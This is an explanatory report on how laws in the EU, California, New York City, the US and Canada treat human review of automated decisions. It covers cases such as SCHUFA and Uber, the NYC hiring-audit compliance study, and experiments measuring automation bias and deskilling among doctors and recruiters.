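Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. Standards could also define words such as "effectively" and "commensurate" more precisely. These standards carry legal weight because the Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it follows the official European standard for that requirement.

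Most of these standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026.

The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply. The duties for listed uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

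The guidelines on classification are also late. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission released only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a software company's blog post, reports that the consultation ended on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

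Until December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 do not require an employer to have a competent person check a hiring tool's rankings. Providers and deployers already have a more general duty on "AI literacy", but the 2026 amendment weakened it. They previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

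## Laws that apply only when no person decides

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class, but under several other laws it can remove most or all of a company's duties. These laws set a threshold that depends on whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A company can avoid those duties by no longer using its system or by having an employee approve the output.

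Lawmakers have drawn the line in different places. They also disagree about what the employee has to do before the decision counts as hers.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A typical example is an online lender's software refusing a loan. Article 22 does not mention testing, but it allows such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or she has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let her ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. It must also tell her about the automated decision and the logic behind it.

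An employee clicking "confirm" does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated, according to 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities. The guidelines require more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Without this ruling, the woman would have had no protection from either company, because a person made the decision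 at the lender, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, would not have counted as making one.

Under the ruling, whether the law applies depends on how much a score influences the decision as well as on who signs the refusal, but the ruling sets no threshold for that influence. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, its staff may be copying the score, or they may have read each file and found the score usually right. The EDPS gives a similar example from Durham in England, where police used a tool that predicts whether a suspect will reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, which some researchers call "quasi-automation".

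### Drivers dismissed by a platform

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what counts as human involvement when it ruled on the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court decided that Uber had not shown that the reviewers' role was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied.

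The two courts disagreed mainly about proof. A dismissed driver can't see what happened in Uber's offices, so if he had to prove that nobody read his file, he would almost always lose. The appeal court expected Uber to show what its employees had contributed.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and that only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

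Uber also says that people are involved in these decisions today (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). That may be a real improvement for drivers or only a change in paperwork. To find out, the authority would need to know how many wrongful deactivations Uber's reviewers catch, but Article 22 doesn't require Uber to measure this.

### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has written down what a reviewer must do. Its rules on automated decision technology cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. They apply when a business uses a system's output to make such a decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) sets out the three things that human involvement requires.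 The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter fails the second condition if she clicks "reject" after seeing only a score, or if she has the whole application but never opens it. The test covers two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, knowing when to act and having the power to do so. It doesn't require the recruiter to catch any particular share of the system's errors.

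If nobody meets the test, the business must assess the risks, notify people before using the system, let them opt out, and explain on request how the system reached its result. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

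These duties mostly concern information and choice. An earlier draft would have required businesses to record certain evaluations of their systems in the risk assessment. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the final version says a business "may consider" policies and training to ensure that its system works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The agency also removed a passage about evaluating whether a system needs human involvement. California therefore has stricter rules for decisions made without a person, but it requires little of the extra testing that the 2019 principle calls for.

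The earlier draft also covered systems that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. The agency changed this wording to "substantially replace" to focus on the riskier uses and make the rules simpler for businesses. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that all the revisions to these rules together are projected to save businesses 83%.

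The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises comments from critics who predicted that companies would escape the agency's rules by adding a person with only "glancing involvement". Some said that businesses had already done this to avoid New York City's law on hiring tools. Others asked the agency to require that reviewers have enough time and resources, because people tend to rely too much on automated systems. The agency answered that analysing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it, and that a business can't "self-certify out of coverage".

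The agency has a point legally, since a business that misdescribes its reviewers breaks the law. But the business itself first decides whether the rules apply. If it decides they don't, it sends no notice, and the people affected may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

*CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (Francis and Gluck, 2025) calls the test a relatively high bar for human involvement, but also says the rules apply only when the human role is "essentially removed or rudimentary". These descriptions can lead to different results. A recruiter who glances at a score and two lines of a CV plays more than a rudimentary role, but she has hardly analysed the relevant information. The number of businesses the rules cover will depend on how the agency treats people like her.

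### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies even when a person makes the final decision, if a tool has enough weight in it. The law, which Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe as in effect since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

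If an employer gives a tool's score 34% of the weight and the interview and work experience 33% each, the law applies. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, the law no longer applies, although the tool makes the same mistakes and has almost the same influence. Few employers have exact weights, so many can describe the same process as either covered by the law or not.

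An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool. The city's law requires a test but doesn't limit what the employer may do after a bad result, which is the reverse of California's rules.

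The same hiring tool can therefore fall under one law and outside another. California's Civil Rights Council also has separate employment rules that apply whenever a system influences or supports a decision, according to Francis and Gluck. The table assumes that a tool scores applicants and a recruiter can override it.

| What the recruiter does | GDPR, Article 22 | California privacy rules | California employment rules | New York City |
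|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every score without reading anything | Applies | Apply | Apply | Applies |
| Studies each application, but gives the score the most weight | Depends on how strongly she draws on the score | Don't apply | Apply | Applies |
| Studies each application and gives the interview more weight than the score | Probably doesn't apply | Don't apply | Apply | Doesn't apply |

### What 155 students found

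*Null Compliance* (2024) tried to find out how many employers follow Local Law 144. For the study, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as if they were looking for a job. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of those that had hired Cornell graduates, plus leading internship providers and employers from a pilot study. Between late October and early November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

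| | Employers | Published a bias audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Listed no jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study doesn't establish mass evasion, though its figures look like it. An employer without a published audit may not use a hiring tool, or may use one in a way the law doesn't cover. It may not know about the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have kept an unfavourable audit private. It may also have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where the students didn't find them. Only some of these employers are breaking the law, and outsiders can't tell which. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

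The study doesn't show how many employers use covered tools, so it can't establish the rate of compliance with the duty to publish. The 14 published audits would mean that 10% complied if 140 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used such tools, but 70% if only 20 did.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, which is a lawful way to avoid the duties. Several employers stated on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone doesn't exempt them from the law. One employer published an audit but said in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

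Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it, which is more direct evidence that employers hold back results. People in the industry said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, had impact ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue them under other discrimination laws. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, less than a thousandth of Uber's fine.

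The evidence that some employers hide bad audits is therefore stronger than the evidence that many add a nominal reviewer to stay outside the law. The 23 replies show that employers often decide the stricter rules don't apply to them, but some of those employers were probably right.

An audit by the New York State Comptroller didn't settle the question either. In December 2025, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When they made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

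The 17 problems concern employers that had published something, so they are little evidence about those that had published nothing. The failed calls matter more for the incentive to avoid the law, because the department relied on complaints and an employer that wrongly treated itself as exempt had little reason to expect a visit. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. An inspector could see what a tool does in a demonstration, but she would still have to find out how much weight recruiters give it.

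### Software that lets a doctor check its reasons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a device if it lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that recommends an antibiotic can qualify for the exemption if it also shows the patient's allergies and kidney results, the guideline it followed and its reasons for rejecting other drugs. If it shows only the drug's name, it is probably a device, even if the calculation is the same.

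A device developer's duties depend on the device's risk. Before selling a device, the developer often has to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective, or as safe and effective as one already on the market. The developer must also run a quality system and report serious incidents. Developers of exempt software have none of these duties.

The exemption depends on what the software shows and what the developer intends, not on what doctors do. The software remains exempt even if a doctor with 40 patients to see follows every recommendation without opening the explanation. The exemption still encourages something more useful than a signature, because developers have to provide information that an attentive doctor could use to catch a mistake.

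The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, such as heart traces, no matter how carefully a doctor checks it. The tumour-detection program whose radiologist never changed a result would therefore be a device however alert she was. The FDA also considers urgency, because a doctor in an emergency may have no time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

In January 2026, the agency relaxed its guidance on the exemption. It had previously treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. A doctor who sees one answer has nothing on the screen to compare it with, so more depends on whether she reads the explanation.

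### Weapons that select their own targets

The US Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the target. The 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a ship is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator selected the ship.

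Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field them. They check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that select targets by themselves but that an operator can override, so adding a nominal supervisor with a stop button doesn't make a weapon semi-autonomous. Supervision does matter for some exceptions. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision does not need the senior review, because an attack may come too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

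The definition is less strict about how the operator selects targets. An operator who approves 80 targets an hour from a software-compiled list has 45 seconds for each. She may know little about any of them, but if the weapon engages only the targets she approved, it is semi-autonomous. The department could still object that her role does not amount to the appropriate human judgement that the directive requires for both kinds of weapon.

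Both kinds of weapon must also pass rigorous tests under realistic conditions, and those in the stricter category face added scrutiny by senior officials. By contrast, a New York employer that moves outside the scope of Local Law 144 no longer has to test at all.

### Canada's scored assessment

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets requirements that rise in steps. It took effect in 2019, and the government has amended it several times, most recently in 2025. It covers both systems that make administrative decisions and systems that only support an official who makes them, so a department can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

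Before using such a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. About 65 questions concern risks, such as how the decision affects people's rights, how hard its effects are to reverse and what data the system uses. About 40 more concern mitigation, such as whether the department has consulted experts, checked its data for bias and given people a way to challenge decisions. Each answer carries points. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may reduce its risk score by 15%.

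| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may decide | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little, brief and reversible | The system alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate and probably reversible | The system alone | At least one kind of expert |
| III | 51–75% | High and difficult to reverse | A person must make the final decision | At least one kind of expert |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person must make the final decision | At least two kinds of expert |

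Higher-level systems also require more staff training. The head of the department has to approve a Level III system, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. At every level, departments have to test their data and systems for bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards.

Suppose a system assesses applications for a disability benefit and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that there are 200 risk points and 60 mitigation points in total. The department's answers give the system 108 risk points, or 54%, which puts it in Level III. The department also earns 50 mitigation points, or 83%, so it may take 15% off the risk score. That leaves 108 × 0.85 = 91.8 points, or about 46%, and the system drops to Level II. With 47 mitigation points, or 78%, the department would have got no reduction.

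Those three points decide whether an official has to make the final decision on each application. A graded rule still has thresholds, and a department near one has the same temptation as an employer in New York to adjust how it describes its system. The department has less to gain than the employer, because a Level II system still needs testing, monitoring and an outside review. But not having an official make the final decision could matter a great deal to an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses.

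The reduction also lets a department compensate for less human control, much as the 2019 principle suggests. It can remove the official's final decision and make up for this with consultation, checks on its data and a route of appeal. But departments earn the points mostly for having these procedures, so one that checks its data badly can earn as many as one that checks it well.

Canada's directive grades systems mainly by their possible impact, and the official's role is only one part of the score. The questionnaire covers whether a system only assists a decision-maker and whether it replaces human judgement, but not what share of the system's errors the official catches. ISO 26262 comes closer to grading control itself, since car engineers have to estimate how many drivers could avoid an accident. At Levels III and IV, where a mistake would do the most damage, the Canadian directive requires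 human control, and a department can't substitute more testing for it.

### Why a line rewards a nominal reviewer

Suppose a law requires employers to test a hiring tool only if nobody reviews its rejections, and one employer's tool wrongly rejects 200 good applicants a year. A proper test would reveal a fault in how the tool reads career breaks, and fixing it would halve the number of wrongful rejections to 100. The employer avoids the test by having a recruiter review all 8,000 of the year's rejections at ten seconds each, which takes her about 22 hours. She catches 5% of the mistakes, so 190 good applicants are still rejected, 90 more than if the law had required the test regardless of human review.

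The numbers are invented, but the incentive exists wherever employing a reviewer costs less than complying with the duties her involvement removes. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies may use a human in the loop to shift liability away from the AI's creator or to reduce regulatory obligations. A company that is sued can then blame the reviewer for missing a mistake, as the employer in the example could blame the recruiter for 190 wrongful rejections it never gave her time to find. Tschider would place more of the responsibility on the people who design and test the system.

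A clear line between decisions made by a person and those made without one has advantages. A small company whose manager interviews every applicant herself can read the rule, see that it doesn't apply, and avoid hiring a statistician. It knows its duties before it buys a tool. Regulators can also write one set of requirements instead of a separate set for each degree of human control. These advantages are greatest when the facts are obvious, as when a website refuses a loan within two seconds at midnight.

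A clear line between decisions made with and without a person is less useful when it depends on what happens inside a company. The company can easily apply the test to itself, but outsiders may find it hard to check the result. French drivers complained about Uber in 2020, and the Dutch authority did not fine the company until August 2026. In New York, 155 students and a team of researchers couldn't establish how many employers the law covered.

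A rule that depended on how much control people retain would remove much of the incentive. If the amount of testing fell in proportion to the share of errors a reviewer catches, the recruiter in the example would reduce her employer's testing by 5%. That reduction would hardly justify her 22 hours, and the employer would do better to fix the tool or give her more time.

However, someone would first have to measure that 5%. An employer could plant errors among the applications, but would have to repeat the test whenever the tool, the staff or the workload changed. It would also have a reason to test its best recruiter on a quiet morning, so a regulator would need to check the measurements. For a shop that hires four people a year, this would cost far more than the harm it could prevent.

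Lawmakers can weaken the incentive without measuring every reviewer. They can make the company prove that its reviewers do more than sign, as the Amsterdam court did, and treat the decision as automated if it can't. They can regulate tools that influence a decision as well as those that make it, as California's employment rules do. Or they can require a basic test even when a person decides, as the US military does for weapons, and add further duties when no person does. With that test, the employer in the example would have found the fault with career breaks whether or not a recruiter approved the rejections.

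## Experiments on how well people catch AI errors

If the law is to depend on how many errors a reviewer catches, someone has to count them. This is difficult in daily work because nobody has a list of the errors that reviewers missed. Researchers instead choose a set of AI outputs that includes known errors, give it to people, and count how many of the errors they correct.

The result depends on the comparison group. Comparing people who get faulty advice with people who work alone shows whether the advice does more harm than good. Comparing people who get faulty advice with people who get only correct advice shows how much damage the errors do, but those with faulty advice might still do better than they would without AI.

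Researchers also have to count false overrides, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

### Spotting errors and being ready to object

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss an error. She may be unable to tell wrong outputs from right ones (low sensitivity), or she may want a lot of evidence before she objects (a high criterion). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple measures of accuracy often don't distinguish between these reasons. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using the theory to study human oversight.

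Suppose software prices 1,000 insurance claims and gets 20 wrong. A clerk reviews every price. She corrects 14 of the 20 errors, so her catch rate is 0.7, but she also changes 49 of the 980 correct prices, or 5%, to wrong ones. The table compares her with two colleagues who are just as good at telling right prices from wrong ones and differ only in how readily they change a price.

| Clerk | Errors caught | Errors missed | False overrides | Wrong prices after review |
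|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects rarely | 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Objects sometimes | 14 | 6 | 49 | 55 |
| Objects often | 18 | 2 | 184 | 186 |

An employer who looked only at catch rates would prefer the third clerk, who leaves 186 wrong prices when the software alone left 20. If all mistakes do equal damage, the employer is better off with no clerk. If a missed error does ten times the damage of a false override, the second clerk is the best of the three, because she cuts the total damage almost by half, while the third does not reduce it.

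The theory calculates both quantities from the catch rate, c, and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, g:

sensitivity = z(c) − z(g)

criterion = −½ × [z(c) + z(g)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. The second clerk has a sensitivity of 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2, and a criterion of 0.56. A sensitivity of zero would mean she changed right and wrong prices equally often. A positive criterion means she is reluctant to object.

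These measures become unstable when a test contains few errors. If a reviewer catches all three errors in a test, z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of errors, which turns 3/3 into 3.5/4, or 87.5%.

### Doctors given wrong answers

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that is one of the clearest measurements of how often people catch AI errors. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. With every image they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the ratings themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

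| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. Even the most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. This is automation bias, because the images they were reading contained evidence against each wrong rating.

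The middle column shows that the radiologists also departed from about a fifth of the correct ratings, so the inexperienced ones were about as likely to reject a correct rating as to fix a wrong one. This gives them a sensitivity of roughly zero, compared with about 0.8 for the very experienced group. These figures are somewhat too low, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong rating but then chose another wrong one counts as having missed the error.

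The experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without an AI rating. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than when they worked without AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial carried out in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference works. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.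 Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

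These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it got only about 62% of the other three right. That is much better than the radiologists' result. But according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors never saw the errors, and the 62% is not exactly the share of errors that doctors caught.

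Every doctor in the trial took the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, though it does show that 20 hours of it were not enough. The trial also had no group without AI, so doctors with a half-faulty assistant may still have done better than they would have alone.

### Recruiters given biased advice

Unlike a wrong diagnosis, discrimination may appear only across many decisions. If a hiring tool prefers a man to an equally qualified woman once, it may be a coincidence. Langer and colleagues point out that researchers have to choose a standard of fairness before they can study how well people detect unfairness.

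In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on human oversight of AI, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay money that someone had lent them. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict who would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, which a "fair" model left out. The generic model strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

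The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from the fair AI and a third saw grades from the generic one. Participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. Those with the generic AI knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally, but neither very closely. When the AI gave one applicant an overall grade two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system.

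Their choices still changed. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians despite the warning.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. This shows that people can resist a system's advice without catching its errors. The professionals ignored much of the advice without singling out the discriminatory part. A small influence on each of the 5,724 decisions made with the generic AI was enough to turn a preference for women into one for men.

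People followed biased advice far more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. The study got usable data from 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online panel. Most were not professional recruiters. For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so that the researchers could exclude answers from anyone who wasn't paying attention.

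In the first round, participants saw no AI recommendations. In the other three, the simulated AI was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. Since participants had to choose three people, they nearly always favoured one group or the other. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| AI recommendations | Probability of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
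| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates about as often as it did, so their review removed almost none of the bias. Even people who said afterwards that the recommendations were poor had often followed them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for a well-paid job, these people were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than without AI.

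This is strong evidence that biased advice can pass through a human reviewer, but weaker evidence that people overlook errors they could have seen. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so a participant who used the AI to choose between them did not make a worse choice for the employer. Each participant also saw the severe bias in only one round, with two recommended names, and a recruiter can hardly recognise a pattern from one example. The employer could find the bias by comparing the results of several hundred rounds.

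The different setups probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. The European professionals chose between applicants with visibly different ages, incomes and interview scores, and had their own opinions about which of these mattered. The American participants had little other information and little time. Neither study gives a catch rate that a company could apply to its own recruiters.

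### Why a better system can have a worse overseer

As a system becomes more reliable, its overseer may catch a smaller share of its errors. One cause is simply that errors become rare, and it affects even a reviewer whose attention never slips. Under signal detection theory, the best threshold for objecting is

threshold = (share of correct outputs / share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false override / cost of a missed error)

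This is a simplified version of the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be if the output is wrong than if it is right to justify an override. With 20 errors in 1,000 insurance claims, and missed errors ten times as costly as false overrides, the threshold is 49 × 1/10, or 4.9. If the software improves to two errors in 1,000, it rises to 49.9. The clerk should then accept a price that looks a little odd, because it is almost certainly correct.

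When the software makes a tenth as many errors as before, the best catch rate for a clerk with a sensitivity of 2.2 falls from about 64% to 24%. The number of errors she misses therefore falls only to about a fifth, from roughly seven per 1,000 claims to one and a half. An insurer that measured her catch rate on the old software and assumed it still applied would get twice as many missed errors as it expected.

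People miss rare things more often. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person, she wrote, can't keep watching for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens. The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, although they had the information they needed to notice the mistake.

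Bainbridge was also concerned about operators losing skill. Operators who no longer do a job by hand get worse at it, and their help tends to be needed in the most difficult situations. They also catch fewer errors as their attention fades during a shift, but a good break may restore their attention. Skill declines over months or years, so a short experiment can't detect the loss.

### Endoscopists after routine AI use

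In a 2025 study in Poland, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such a loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. The researchers compared examinations from before and after several centres introduced AI, using only those done without it.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site. This is a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected such a large and consistent drop, and that each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to an article on the website of The Hospitalist.

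The main objection is that the study was observational and compared two periods without a group of similar doctors who never used AI, so it can't rule out that something else changed between them. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had more examinations to do each day. The analysis accounted for the patients' age and sex, which answers only part of this objection.

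Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor used to a program that marks suspicious spots may look less carefully when it is off, although she could still find the adenomas if she tried. The researchers referred to a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which covers both explanations. A reminder might be enough to fix inattention, but lost skill would take practice to restore.

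By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues, interprets the study's findings as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI over time. The two findings can both be true, because a doctor may get better at working with a program and worse at working without it.

The unaided detection rate matters for oversight when the AI misses an adenoma and the doctor has to find it. The Polish study didn't measure how often this happened. A doctor who finds a fifth fewer adenomas without AI would probably also find fewer of those the AI misses, but the drop could be larger or smaller than a fifth.

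### What helps

In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors judged six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three other language models.

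Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be very small or quite large. The gain is about half the 14-point drop that faulty advice caused in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different models and doctors.

The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which of them worked. If it was the traffic light, much of the benefit came from the three other models, which had in effect checked the recommendation before the doctor did. This check works only as long as those models don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. If they do, a green light on a wrong answer could make the doctor less careful than having no light.

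Reviewers can't simply copy an AI's answer if they have to form their own opinion before seeing it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that people over-relied on AI less when the design forced them to think, for example by asking for their decision before showing the AI's suggestion. Participants liked these designs less.

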